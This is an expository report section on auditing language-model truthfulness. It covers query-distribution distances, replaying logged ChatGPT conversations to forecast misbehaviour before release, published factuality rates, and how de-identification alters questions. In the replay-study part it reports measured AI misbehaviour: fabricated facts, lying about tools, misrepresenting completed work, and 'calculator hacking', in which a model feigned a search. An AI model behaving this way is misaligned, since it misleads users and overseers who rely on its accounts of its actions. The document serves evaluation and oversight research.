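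### Measuring how far a test is from real use

The total variation distance between category shares is the easiest to interpret of three common measures of the mismatch between two sets of queries. Even two random samples from the same source differ a little, so auditors need to know how much distance chance alone produces. Suh and Chang (2026), in *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling*, estimated this by repeatedly splitting one collection of conversations into random halves. Two public collections differed by 13 points in what users were trying to do, compared with about 1.3 points for random halves.

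The auditor can also compare the queries' embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model assigns to texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The auditor can measure the distance between the average embeddings of the two sets, or between their full distributions. The result depends on which model makes the embeddings. *Not All Queries Need Rewriting* (2026) measured how far the queries in several search benchmarks lay from a model's training queries. A set of scientific claims was slightly farther away than a set of questions about COVID-19 with one embedding model, and slightly nearer with another.

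The auditor can also train a classifier to predict which set a query came from. With equal numbers from each set, an accuracy of 50% means that the classifier can't distinguish them. The best possible accuracy is (1 + d)/2, where d is the total variation distance, so a classifier that is right 75% of the time shows that the distance is at least 50 points. Classifiers detect differences that categories don't capture. Suh and Chang matched public collections on topic and task, and their classifier could still separate them. But a classifier may rely on punctuation or greetings, which may not affect whether the answers are true.

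The distances don't translate into differences in performance. Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, divided WildChat prompts by date, user type and place. They trained small models on prompts from one group, had them answer prompts from a second group, and compared the answers with those of models trained on the second group. The similarity score in the table runs from 0 to 1, and random samples of the prompts scored 0.96.

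| Prompts divided by | Average similarity | Comparisons lost by the model trained on the other group |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 0.54 | 44% |
| Type of user | 0.61 | 87% |
| Place | 0.05 | 88% |

Prompts differed less between types of user than between periods, yet the models lost about twice as often in the tests by type of user. Prompts differed much more between places than between types of user, but the models lost at almost the same rate. The rows are not fully comparable, because in the tests by date both models had trained on prompts from the earlier months. The study also measured which answer another language model preferred rather than which was true. Even so, the results give an auditor no reason to think that halving the distance between two sets of prompts would halve the error.

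### A comparison of safety prompts with real queries

In 2026, Kaur compared two well-known tests, AdvBench (520 prompts) and HarmBench (400 prompts), with 9,089 real queries. Both tests consist of harmful requests for checking whether a model refuses, so they don't measure truthfulness. The real queries were opening messages from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of conversations from websites where volunteers try out and compare models.

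Kaur used embeddings to compare prompts and found an average similarity of 0.19 among the tests' own prompts and 0.055 between those prompts and the real queries. A simpler method based on shared words gave 0.18 and 0.057. The two tests were about as far from each other as from the real queries, so combining them would not represent ordinary use much better.

Requests for help with crimes predictably differ from everyday questions. The first comparison also partly reflects the tests' narrow subject, since two random real queries, such as one about a recipe and one about a spreadsheet, would have little in common either. Kaur notes that LMSYS-Chat-1M represents ordinary use and not deliberate attacks, so the tests might closely resemble real attacks.

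The more general point in Kaur's paper applies directly to truthfulness. If a model states no falsehoods in answer to 520 independent test questions, the auditor can be 95% confident that its falsehood rate on questions of that kind is below 0.57%. Without an assumption that links the test to real use, this result puts no upper limit on the rate that users see, because the model's falsehoods could all occur on a kind of question that is very common in practice but very rare in the test.

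The measured distance between two sets of queries doesn't show how much their falsehood rates differ. "Who was prime minister in 1934?" and "Who was prime minister in 1834?" are almost identical as text, but a model may be much more likely to get the second one wrong. If an auditor translated an entire test into French, the distance would be large, but the falsehood rate might hardly change. A small distance can also mean that the measure is insensitive. Lin and colleagues compared the original maths problems with versions that had different logic, and most of the language models they used for the comparison showed almost complete overlap.

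Distances are useful for finding missing categories and for deciding which frame to examine more closely. To learn whether test questions are as hard as real ones, the auditor has to judge the model's answers to some real queries in each category. A small sample can be enough. In the example, 200 real questions about details of particular things would give a rate of about 15%, give or take 5 points, which is clearly below the test's 30%. Using that rate for the category would lower the reweighted estimate from 5.7% to about 4.2%.

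## Sampling logged production traffic

A developer can avoid most of these corrections by drawing the audit's questions from its own logs. The logged answers come from a model already in use, so to audit a new model before release, the auditor resamples, or replays, the logged conversations with the new model.

### From log to audit item

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe this method and test it on ChatGPT conversations. Applied to truthfulness, it has five steps:

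1. The auditor draws user messages uniformly at random from all eligible messages in a recent period.
2. The auditor cuts each conversation off after the drawn message. The old model's earlier replies stay in, but its reply to this message and everything later go.
3. The audited model writes a new reply to this conversation prefix, with the hidden instructions, tools and settings that users will get.
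4. A judge, usually another language model, decides whether the new reply contains a falsehood. The auditor fixes the judge's instructions at this point.
5. After release, the auditor draws messages from the new model's own traffic, and the same judge assesses the replies that users received.

Until the fifth step, the result is a forecast. Every message has the same chance of selection, so it forecasts the per-query rate.

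Suppose a user asks which museums in Vienna open on Mondays, gets a list, and then asks which of them are free for children. An auditor who samples the second message gives the new model both questions and the old model's list. If that list wrongly includes a museum that closes on Mondays, the new model may repeat a mistake that it would not have made in real use, where it would be working from its own list.

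The replay also stops after one reply, so it can't show how the user would have responded. Williams and colleagues simulated several turns in preliminary experiments but found no meaningful improvement in their estimates.

Before finalizing the judge's instructions, the researchers also used software to search the replayed answers for kinds of misbehaviour not yet listed. In hindsight, this search would have caught a behaviour they call calculator hacking, which appeared with GPT-5.1. The model used its browser tool as a calculator while acting as though it had run a search. An auditor could look for new kinds of falsehood in the same way.

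### How well the forecasts matched

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. The conversations came from deployments of the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which reason before they answer. For each model after the first, they replayed its predecessor's conversations, forecast how often the new model would misbehave in each of 20 ways, and compared the forecasts with the rates after release.

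The 20 categories cover disallowed content, such as harassment, and misaligned behaviour, such as lying about tools, but not general factual accuracy. The closest category, "fabricated facts", applies when a model presents something as true although its own reasoning indicates otherwise, so honest mistakes don't count. GPT-5.2 did this in about 0.27% of its replies. In OpenAI's separate factuality test, 5.8% of the same model's responses contained a major factual error, according to the website Aigazine, which transcribed the company's charts. The study is therefore evidence about replay as a method, but it doesn't prove that replay predicts falsehood rates.

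Across 60 pairs of forecast and outcome, the correlation was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. The median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's summary of the study, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). If a behaviour occurs 10 times in 100,000 replies, an error of that size means a forecast of 15 or about 6.7.

The correlation is less impressive than it looks. Some behaviours occur about once in 100,000 replies and others several hundred times, so any forecast that separates the common ones from the rare ones will correlate strongly with the outcome. For the 20 categories in GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 between forecast and outcome, while reusing GPT-5.2's rates as the forecast gives 0.87.

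Williams and colleagues preregistered the hypothesis that replay would beat this assumption of no change, but the result didn't support it. Replay did better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score, which penalises forecasts that gave the observed counts a low probability, was slightly worse (p = 0.66). An earlier version of the analysis was more favourable to replay, which did better in 12 categories (p = 0.20). The researchers then found that they had mistyped GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which had made the assumption of no change score worse than it should have.

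Replay was more useful when behaviour changed. Among categories whose rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, it was closer than the old rate in 8 of 11, against 3 of 9 among the rest. It also beat estimates from deliberately difficult prompts in 6 of the 9 categories that allowed the comparison. The five categories closest to truthfulness show how uneven the results were (rates per 100,000 replies):

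| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Concealed uncertainty | 244 | 339 | 247 |
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Misrepresented completion of work | 256 | 281 | 259 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The rate of lying about tools tripled, and replay predicted the new rate almost exactly. Replay predicted that the rate of fabricated facts would halve, but it rose. For calculator hacking, replay's forecast was 21 times too low, while using GPT-5.2's old rate as the forecast would have been only about 3 times too low.

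These forecasts were also not made entirely in advance. The researchers registered predictions in March 2026, improved the replay system after GPT-5.4's release, and registered new predictions in April, before they looked at the outcomes. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) contains an earlier forecast, which implies about 47 violations of the harassment policy per 100,000 outputs. Williams and colleagues later observed 63, so the revised system's forecast of 36.5 was further off than the original. One category is not enough to judge the revision as a whole, but this result shows that a more realistic replay is not necessarily more accurate in every category.

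If forecasts of factual errors were also off by a factor of 1.5, a model with a true falsehood rate of 5% could get a forecast of 7.5% or 3.3%. Forecasts that accurate could distinguish a good model from a bad one, but couldn't certify a rate to within a percentage point. Factual errors are much more common than the behaviours in the study, so fewer queries are needed to measure them. About 1,800 random queries are enough to measure a 5% rate to within a percentage point, which makes bias in the replay a larger concern than chance.

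### Why forecasts miss

A replay can go wrong because users ask the new model different things, or because the replay doesn't reproduce the conditions in which the model really works. Write r(X→Y) for the falsehood rate of model X on conversation prefixes from model Y's traffic, and r(X) for its rate in real use. The forecast is r(X→Y), and

r(X→Y) / r(X) = [r(X→Y) / r(X→X)] × [r(X→X) / r(X)].

The first factor on the right compares the same model on old and new prefixes, so it isolates the effect of changed conversations. The second compares a model's replayed answers with its real answers on the same kind of traffic, so it isolates the effect of an unfaithful replay.

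Suppose a new model's real falsehood rate is 5%. Replaying its own users' conversations gives a rate of 4%, and the forecast from its predecessor's conversations was 4.4%. Unfaithful replay contributes a factor of 0.8 (4/5) and the difference in conversations a factor of 1.1 (4.4/4), so the forecast is 12% too low. Unfaithful replay alone would have made it 20% too low, but the older conversations were slightly harder, which offset part of the error.

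For GPT-5.4, the replay conditions caused most of the largest errors. With a perfectly faithful replay, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was software that generated replies differently from the system serving ChatGPT. They have since fixed that software. This is encouraging because a developer can repair its software but can't stop users from changing what they ask. However, the comparison covers successive versions of one chatbot over a few months, and the researchers caution that it doesn't show the method would still work after a sudden change in what a model can do.

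Nobody can calculate the first factor before release, because it requires traffic from the new model. An auditor can check the replay conditions before then by replaying the old model on its own conversations and comparing the replayed responses with those it gave users. OpenAI made this comparison with GPT-5.4 for its GPT-5.5 forecasts and acknowledged that the estimates were sometimes significantly biased.

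Such a check also allows a rough correction. If the old model's falsehood rate is 5% in real use and 4% in replay, and the new model's is 3.2% in replay, scaling up by the same ratio gives an estimate of 4% for the new model in real use. This assumes that replay understates both models' rates by the same proportion, which is doubtful if, for instance, the new model searches the web far more often.

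### How recent the logs should be

A long window of logs covers more kinds of questions and evens out seasonal swings, while a short recent one contains questions closer to those users will ask after release. Williams and colleagues used long windows. Their GPT-5 conversations span three months, and their GPT-5.2 conversations end on 31 January 2026, almost six weeks before the GPT-5.4 conversations begin.

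They later concluded that recent logs might have been better. In the typical category, the rate of misbehaviour varied more from week to week under one model than between that model and the next, but in the categories that varied most, it varied more between models. OpenAI also changed ChatGPT's hidden instructions during these periods, so some of the weekly variation may have come from those changes rather than from users.

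For a consumer chatbot, the last four full weeks seem a reasonable default sampling window. The auditor can calculate a separate falsehood rate for each week. If the four rates differ by more than chance would explain, the forecast needs a wider margin of error than one based on sample size alone.

### Answers that depend on web search

Calculator hacking involved the browser tool, and Williams and colleagues attribute the 21-fold miss mainly to the replay conditions. Truthfulness audits can have the same problem, because a replay that doesn't reproduce the browser accurately may not reproduce the answers that depend on it.

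Logged questions can be hard to replay when the facts have changed. Suppose a user asked in January which team led a football league. If the auditor replays the question in March with live search, the model finds March's table, while the earlier part of the conversation may still discuss January's results. The auditor could tell the model that it is March and judge the answer by March's facts, but some conversations will then make little sense. Or the auditor could supply the pages the old model found in January and judge by January's facts. This requires the developer to have saved those pages, and it fails when the new model searches for something else.

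Agents pose a harder problem, since one task can involve hundreds of actions on files and online services. If an unreleased model repeated those actions on live systems, it could cause the damage the test is meant to predict. OpenAI therefore has another language model simulate the tools' responses. Williams and colleagues tested this on roughly 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI's employees used the coding agent Codex.

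The imitating model had the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only access to online services. A judge model then compared a real continuation with a simulated one and tried to pick the real one. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time without these aids and 49.5% of the time with all of them, where 50% would mean that it couldn't tell them apart. When OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on 54,218 internal Codex tasks with a newer judge, the judge picked the simulated one 42.6% of the time.

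A truthfulness audit needs simulated tools to be accurate as well as realistic. A simulated search result can look genuine but contain an invented date, and a model that repeats the date states a falsehood it would not have stated in real use. Because searching the web, unlike editing files, normally changes nothing, auditors of factual answers can use real search and simulate only the tools that alter something. Real search doesn't solve the problem of dates, and Williams and colleagues didn't test simulated tools on ChatGPT's web searches.

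A limited release avoids the replay. In an A/B test, the developer gives the new model to some users while the rest keep the old one, so the questions, tools and follow-up messages are real. OpenAI used A/B tests before GPT-5.2's full release to estimate that the Thinking version was deceptive in 1.6% of production traffic. That figure covers fabricated facts and citations, but again not honest mistakes.

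OpenAI measured GPT-5's sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, both on a fixed set of prompts resembling production traffic and in live A/B tests. On the fixed prompts, the fast version, gpt-5-main, had a sycophancy score 64% lower than GPT-4o's. In early A/B tests, sycophancy was 69% lower for free users and 75% lower for paying users. The two methods roughly agreed on the size of the improvement, but they might not agree on the absolute level, which is what a certificate states. Live tests also have the drawback of exposing real people to falsehoods before the audit is finished.

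### What the logs leave out

Williams and colleagues used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They excluded Temporary Chats (which ChatGPT doesn't keep in the user's history), employees' conversations, and traffic from ChatGPT Enterprise, the API and Codex. They also dropped conversations with file attachments because of technical limits in their software. The one exception was the experiment with simulated tools, which used employees' Codex sessions.

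Enterprise and API use would need their own certificates anyway, but the other exclusions remove part of what a certificate for the consumer product should cover. Temporary chats and the conversations of people who opt out may concern more sensitive matters than the rest. Questions about attached files allow a different kind of error, in which the model misreports the contents of a contract or a set of blood test results. A sample without files can't be used to measure how often the model makes this error.

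The study also included only conversations with Thinking models. OpenAI runs safety tests at the lowest reasoning settings to reflect the vast majority of usage, according to *GPT-5.6* (2026), a system card for the August versions of that model. If usage was similar during the study, its conversations came from a minority of ChatGPT traffic.

Checking the forecast after release doesn't expose these gaps, because Williams and colleagues applied the same filters to the later traffic. Suppose 15% of messages involve attached files, and 9% of the answers to them contain a falsehood, compared with 4% of other answers. The true overall rate is 4.75%. A replay without files could forecast 4%, the check on filtered live traffic would also give 4%, and the developer would conclude that the forecast was perfect. Williams and colleagues don't report how much traffic each exclusion removed, so a certifier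 can't put bounds on the true rate.

A uniform sample of eligible traffic contains few of the rare questions on which a falsehood could do the most harm. If one message in 2,000 asks about the dose of a medicine, a sample of 10,000 will include about five. The auditor can draw 500 more of these questions, report their falsehood rate separately, and weight them by their actual share of traffic when calculating the overall rate. Williams and colleagues suggest the same approach for rare misbehaviour, since their method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages.

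### The factuality rates that OpenAI publishes

OpenAI has published falsehood rates for prompts that it calls representative of real ChatGPT conversations. The first set came with GPT-5 in August 2025, when the models could browse the web. The company's chart, OpenAI's most detailed factuality result for that release, gives the share of claims with any error and the share of responses with at least one major error:

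| Model | Claims with an error | Responses with a major error | Correct claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| o3 (its predecessor) | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| GPT-4o (its predecessor) | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

The figures for gpt-5-thinking imply about one wrong claim for every three responses, but only 4.8% of responses had a major error. OpenAI didn't publish the share of responses with any error, which could be several times higher. There is also no rate for ChatGPT as a whole, in which software sent each message to either the fast model or the thinking model. If the fast model had handled 80% of messages, and both models had kept the same error rates on the messages they received, about 10% of responses would have contained a major error.

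OpenAI described the sample only as "prompts representative of real ChatGPT production conversations". It didn't give the number of prompts, their dates or languages, or the rule for choosing them. Readers can't infer the rule from the word "representative", because in the same system card OpenAI described a set of prompts for testing disallowed content as both representative of production data and designed to be more challenging.

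In December 2025, OpenAI used the same description for its tests of GPT-5.2 and reported that, with browsing, fewer than 1% of the model's claims were wrong in each of five subject areas. Aigazine transcribed the overall figures as errors in 0.8% of claims and major errors in 5.8% of responses.

Aigazine's figures for GPT-5 Thinking in this test are hard to reconcile with the August ones. The share of wrong claims fell from 4.5% to 1.1%, while the share of responses with a major error rose from 4.8% to 7.3%, even though the model is nominally the same and the prompts have the same description. The prompts, the model's settings, its access to search or the grading must have changed, but the system card doesn't explain which. A reader who compared August's 4.8% with December's 5.8% would wrongly conclude that GPT-5.2 was less accurate than GPT-5.

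The results that OpenAI gave with several releases in 2026 describe harder samples, and mostly as improvements on an earlier model:

- For GPT-5.4 in March, OpenAI used prompts on which users had flagged factual errors. Individual claims were 33% less likely to be false than GPT-5.2's, and responses were 18% less likely to contain an error, in a statement quoted in Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.4 doubles down on safety as competition heats up*.
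- For GPT-5.5 Instant, a fast model, OpenAI reported 52.5% fewer false claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on high-stakes prompts about subjects such as medicine and law, and 37.3% fewer on conversations that users had flagged.
- For the August version of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI reported roughly 60% fewer errors than GPT-5.5 Instant on each of three sets: conversations heavy in factual content, flagged conversations, and difficult medical, legal and financial prompts.
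- For GPT-6 Astra in September, OpenAI used flagged conversations again. It also checked whether the model repeated the specific error that the user had reported, and found this significantly less likely than with GPT-5.6 Sol.

Of the three sets, the conversations heavy in factual content are the closest to a representative sample. They could be used to estimate an error rate for people who ask factual questions if OpenAI disclosed how it decided which conversations qualify. But the company states that none of the three sets reflects how often errors occur in production or what the average user experiences. OpenAI says it wants to test difficult areas and have a sensitive measure for research, and hard prompts suit that aim. A certifier can't use them to establish a baseline error rate for real use, or infer one from a 60% reduction, which could mean a fall from 20% to 8% or from 2% to 0.8%.

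The announcement of Astra included absolute hallucination rates, but they changed within hours. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the page. Astra's listed rate went from 4.2% to 2% and back, and GPT-5.6 Sol's went from 12.2% to 9.4% and back. Astra's rate was therefore 66% lower than Sol's in one version and 79% lower in the other.

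OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points with the exact version of the model, the surrounding software and the test run. Variation of that size is as large as a 4% rate itself. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, pointed out to her that the system card omits the number of test items in the company's internal hallucination test. With 500 items, a measured rate of 4.2% has a margin of error of about 1.8 points from sampling alone, and with 10,000 items the margin is 0.4 points. Without the number of items, an outsider can't tell how much of the difference between 4.2% and 2% could be due to chance.

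## What removing personal information does to logged questions

Before OpenAI replayed its ChatGPT conversations, software removed account identifiers and other identifying details. This protects the people in the logs, but it can also change a question's meaning. Williams and colleagues didn't measure this effect separately. It probably matters more for truthfulness than for most of the behaviours they studied, because factual questions often depend on names, places and dates that a privacy filter may remove.

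### One question under six techniques

Suppose a user writes, "I'm Dana Whitfield from Akron, and I'm having an argument with my brother. How did Hillary Clinton vote on the Iraq War resolution in 2002?" Clinton, then a senator, voted for it. The table shows how six techniques change the question if they treat all personal names alike.

| Technique | Question the model gets | Effect |
|---|---|---|
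| Redaction | How did REDACTED vote on the Iraq War resolution in 2002? | Unanswerable |
| Category labels | How did PERSON vote on the Iraq War resolution in 2002? | Unanswerable |
| Consistent placeholders | How did PERSON-2 vote on the Iraq War resolution in 2002? | Unanswerable, though PERSON-2 is clearly not the user, who is PERSON-1 |
| Realistic substitute names | How did Patty Murray vote on the Iraq War resolution in 2002? | The correct answer changes, because Murray voted against |
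| Rewriting by a model | How did a well-known senator vote on the Iraq War resolution in 2002? | The answer depends on the senator |
| Dropping the item | None | The sample loses a question about a politician |

All six also remove the user's name and home town, which does no harm here because the answer doesn't depend on them. If she had asked who represents her in Congress, the answer would have depended on her living in Akron.

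Consistent placeholders are useful when the conversation contains the answer. If a user pastes an email thread and asks who first suggested a meeting, "PERSON-3" can be a correct answer. Placeholders don't help with questions about the outside world, since even a model with web search can't look up "PERSON-2".

*SurrogateShield* (2026) argues for realistic substitutes mainly because they keep the text natural. In *Say Something Else*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested them with seven recent models, including GPT-5.4, which drafted messages for people who wanted to keep some facts private. Replacing those facts with plausible alternatives preserved 98.5% of the messages' usefulness, compared with 86.6% for leaving them out. An invented reason for a day off can serve as well as the real one, but replacing a senator's name with an invented one changes a question about the senator's votes,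 because the invented senator has no voting record. A model that reports a vote anyway states a falsehood that the original question would not have prompted.

Some tools store the original names and put them back into the answer. If a tool has replaced Clinton with Murray and the model truthfully replies that Murray voted against the resolution, restoring the name produces the false statement that Clinton voted against it. The auditor therefore has to judge the answer before restoring the original names.

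In long conversations, substitution can also introduce errors into earlier replies. If the old model correctly said that Clinton voted for the resolution, replacing "Clinton" with "Murray" makes that reply false, and the new model may repeat the error when given the altered conversation.

De-identification can also interfere with judging. If the developer masks names in answers that users have already received, the judge can't check whether a claim such as "PERSON-2 voted for it" is true. Such an answer may count as free of falsehoods because it contains nothing the judge can check.

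### Altered questions and lost questions

De-identification can distort the falsehood rate by altering questions, so that the model answers something the user didn't ask, or by removing them from the sample. Let l be the share of questions lost and a the share of the remaining questions that de-identification alters. Then

measured − true = a (r_altered − r_original) + l (R_kept − R_lost).

Here r_original and r_altered are the falsehood rates on the altered questions before and after the change. R_kept and R_lost are the falsehood rates on the questions kept in the sample and the questions dropped from it, all in their original wording. The second term is the same coverage error that arises when a sampling frame leaves out some users.

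Either term can be positive or negative. Suppose 10% of questions are about named people, and the model gives false answers to 12% of them and to 4% of all other questions. The true rate of false answers is 4.8%. Dropping the questions about people lowers the measured rate to 4.0%. Replacing the names with placeholders lowers it to 3.6% if the model always replies that it can't tell who the question is about. Replacing them with invented names raises it to 6.6% if the model makes up an answer 30% of the time.

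If users mostly ask about celebrities, the model might give false answers to only 2% of the questions about people. The true rate of false answers would then be 3.8%, and dropping the questions about people would raise the measured rate to 4.0%.

The direction therefore depends partly on which names a filter removes. OpenAI (2026) designed its Privacy Filter, a free model that finds personal details in text, to label only the names of private people, so Clinton's name should remain. In practice, the filter sometimes removes the names of well-known public figures too, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI releases open source model that strips personal data from text*.

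A filter is presumably more likely to remove the name of a town councillor, who is a public figure but appears in few texts, than the name of a famous politician. The sample would then keep questions about famous politicians and lose or alter those about obscure ones, on which models tend to make more mistakes. If the model declines to answer the altered questions, the audit will understate the falsehood rate.

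A filter also has to use context to tell what a name refers to. *PRvL* (Garza, Kotal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "Jordan", which may be a person or a country. A filter that mistook the country for a person would spoil questions about Jordan's history or economy without protecting anyone.

### Benchmark scores with and without names

Deußer, Hahnbück and colleagues (2026), in *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models*, tested five models on 6,210 questions from eleven benchmarks. Each model answered the original questions and a version with consistent placeholders. The researchers restored the original names in each answer before scoring it.

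Most scores fell by a few points, but two benchmarks that bear directly on factual accuracy gave very different results. RGB tests whether a model can answer from documents supplied with the question, and TruthfulQA tests whether it avoids common misconceptions.

| Model | RGB, original | RGB, placeholders | TruthfulQA, original | TruthfulQA, placeholders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
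| Teuken-7B | 0.53 | 0.31 | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.69 | 0.34 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 0.63 | 0.39 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.82 | 0.38 | 0.69 | 0.74 |

Before rounding, the drops on RGB ranged from 0.22 to 0.47. TruthfulQA scores rose for four models and were almost unchanged for GPT-4o mini.

Deußer and colleagues plausibly suggest that names in TruthfulQA questions trigger false associations that the models memorised in training. *Improving LLM's Attachment to External Knowledge In Dialogue Generation Tasks* (2025) hides names for a related reason, to make models rely on the facts supplied to them.

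But placeholders can also raise a score without making the model more truthful. In one medical question, the software replaced three of the four answer options with placeholders, leaving only A readable. The model leaned towards A and got the point, although the paper lists C as the reference answer. In a physics question, the model chose the right option both times but got the point only for the masked version, apparently because it formatted the answer differently. With 500 questions, each TruthfulQA score has a margin of error of about 4 points, so Gemma's one-point gain is too small to show an improvement.

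The drops on RGB are too large to explain this way, but a lower score doesn't necessarily mean more falsehoods. When Deußer and colleagues asked which country in Europe has the most Nobel laureates in science, with "Europe" masked, the model gave an empty label instead of a country. The benchmark counts this as wrong, but a truthfulness audit would count it as a non-answer.

In another question, the model had to say what had happened to the euro when its price rose from $1.36 to $1.40. With the amounts masked, the model answered that the euro had lost value, which an audit would count as false. A benchmark score doesn't separate these two kinds of failure, so an auditor can't convert the drop on RGB into a change in the falsehood rate.

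Counting the masked details also doesn't tell an auditor how much masking distorts the results. Deußer and colleagues found no significant correlation between the number of details and the loss of accuracy. MuSR, a set of long reasoning puzzles, averages 67 masked details per question, close to RGB's 79, but masking hardly changed its scores.

The choice of technique matters more. GPT-4o mini scored 0.70 on MuSR with consistent placeholders, 0.58 with category labels and 0.52 with redaction, presumably because solving the puzzles requires telling several characters apart. Telling the model that details were missing made no consistent difference.

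### Tests with newer models

The models in that study are older and mostly smaller than those a certifier would audit now. Masking lowered scores more for the more capable models, with an average drop of 6.9 points for Qwen2.5-72B and 2.3 points for Teuken-7B. If this trend continued, current models would lose even more.

Zhou, Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting*, found the opposite trend. They took 315 real prompts rich in personal details from WildChat and ShareGPT, another public collection of chats. For each prompt and each of nine models, they searched for the most heavily masked version that still produced an answer GPT-4o judged acceptable. For GPT-5, they could redact 85.7% of the details and replace another 8.6% with vaguer descriptions, so 5.7% had to stay unchanged. For the smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, they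 could redact 19.3%.

The two results are compatible. Deußer and colleagues masked everything their software found, while Zhou and colleagues kept the details the model needed. Capable models don't need most personal details, but the few they do need may include the politician's name. If each prompt contains five details, 5.7% of details could be spread over more than a quarter of the prompts.

Other results also vary with the task. *Redakto* (Saha, Röhr and Bießmann, 2026) reports that de-identified legal and medical texts were about as useful as the originals. In *LLM-Redactor* (2026), a judge model preferred the answer to the original prompt in 75% to 80% of cases, although the tests used small models and at most 50 prompts each.

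None of these studies compared falsehood rates on real factual questions before and after de-identification. Zhou and colleagues come closest, but their judge assessed whether the answers to the real prompts were still good enough, and a fluent answer with an invented vote might pass. They also used medical and legal exam questions with known answers, but only ones every model had answered correctly five times out of five, so masking could lower the scores but not raise them.

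OpenAI's replay study can't isolate any effect of de-identification on the answers. ChatGPT wrote its real answers to the users' original messages, while the replayed model received de-identified ones, but the two setups also differed in software and tools. OpenAI would have to replay the same conversations both with and without de-identification.

### Details that a filter misses

De-identification can also miss personal information. The software that Deußer and colleagues used finds just over 91% of personal details. If a conversation contains five details and the software has a 9% chance of missing each one, independently of the others, there is a 38% chance that at least one remains.

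Personal information may be harder to remove from real conversations than from test data. In *A Comparative Study of Light-Weight Language Models for PII Masking*, Acharya and Shrestha (2025) trained two small models that did about as well as leading large ones on a benchmark, but performance dropped on informal messages from a live chat server. OpenAI warns that its filter can miss uncommon names and regional naming conventions, and may do worse on text that isn't in English. It may therefore give the least protection to people whose names and languages were rare in its training data.

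Removing every name and number from a text still leaves clues to identity in the context. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, used language models with web search to link 6 of 24 anonymised interviews with scientists to specific published works. *AgentDoxx* (2026) extended this to all 1,250 interviews in the same collection, which also covers other professions. A first pass produced a confident guess at the person's identity for 124 interviews (9.9%), before the guesses were checked.

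Those interviews describe people's work at length, so they reveal much more than a single question about a Senate vote. Zhou and colleagues tested models that had only the prompt text and no web search. After masking, the models' success rate fell from 90.3% to zero for naming people in WildChat prompts, and from 85.4% to 8.0% for identifying occupations. A long conversation about someone's research or illness is probably closer to the interviews, especially if an attacker can search the web.

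Developers who worry about missing personal details tend to mask more text. OpenAI's filter lets them adjust how aggressively it masks, and the more aggressive settings catch more personal details but also remove more harmless text. An audit that uses those settings will have fewer privacy leaks but more damaged questions.

Rewriting prompts can protect privacy and preserve response quality better than masking personal details. *Adaptive Text Anonymization* (Loiseau, Sileo and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods on real ChatGPT prompts that contained such details. Ordinary detection and masking scored 75.4 out of 100 for privacy and 70.3 for response quality. A model that rewrote the prompts using automatically improved instructions scored 98.0 and 79.3.

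Removing personal information requires precise rewriting. In one example, a post mentioned "busy uni days", which revealed that the writer had been to university. Changing this to "academic days" still revealed it, while "weekdays" removed it and kept the rest of the meaning. But a rewriting model could also turn "Hillary Clinton" into "a well-known senator", and the quality score doesn't measure how often such changes affect the facts.

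### Masking only what the question doesn't need

The most obvious remedy is to remove Dana Whitfield and Akron but keep Hillary Clinton. *PII-Bench* (Shen, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach with GPT-4o on 200 descriptions of people, each paired with a question. It measured privacy as the share of personal details hidden, and usefulness by comparing the response to the redacted text with the response to the original.

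| Details masked | Privacy | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| All | 1.00 | 0.52 |
| Only those irrelevant to the question | 0.83 | 0.89 |

Selective masking avoided most of the loss, but it requires knowing which details are irrelevant. When GPT-4o picked out the details a question needed, it scored 0.63 out of 1, and better prompting raised this to 0.72. People scored 0.95. The table may also show selective masking at close to its best. The benchmark's questions need an average of 2.3 of the 13.3 details in the text, so perfect selection would hide about 83% of the details, which matches the privacy score that Shen and colleagues report.

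The benchmark's texts are mostly synthetic, and its questions depend on information in those texts. Questions about public figures may be easier to handle, because a simple rule could keep officeholders' names whenever the user asks about their public acts. But a question about a village councillor can reveal where the user lives. The developer could keep such questions for automated scoring without showing them to anyone outside.

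### Scoring the original questions in a secure environment

A developer can avoid altering any questions by running the audit inside its own systems. The audited model answers the original questions, a judge model checks the answers, and the developer releases only the totals, such as 48 false answers out of 1,000. This removes the distortion from de-identification, so it seems the best default way to measure the falsehood rate reported on a certificate.

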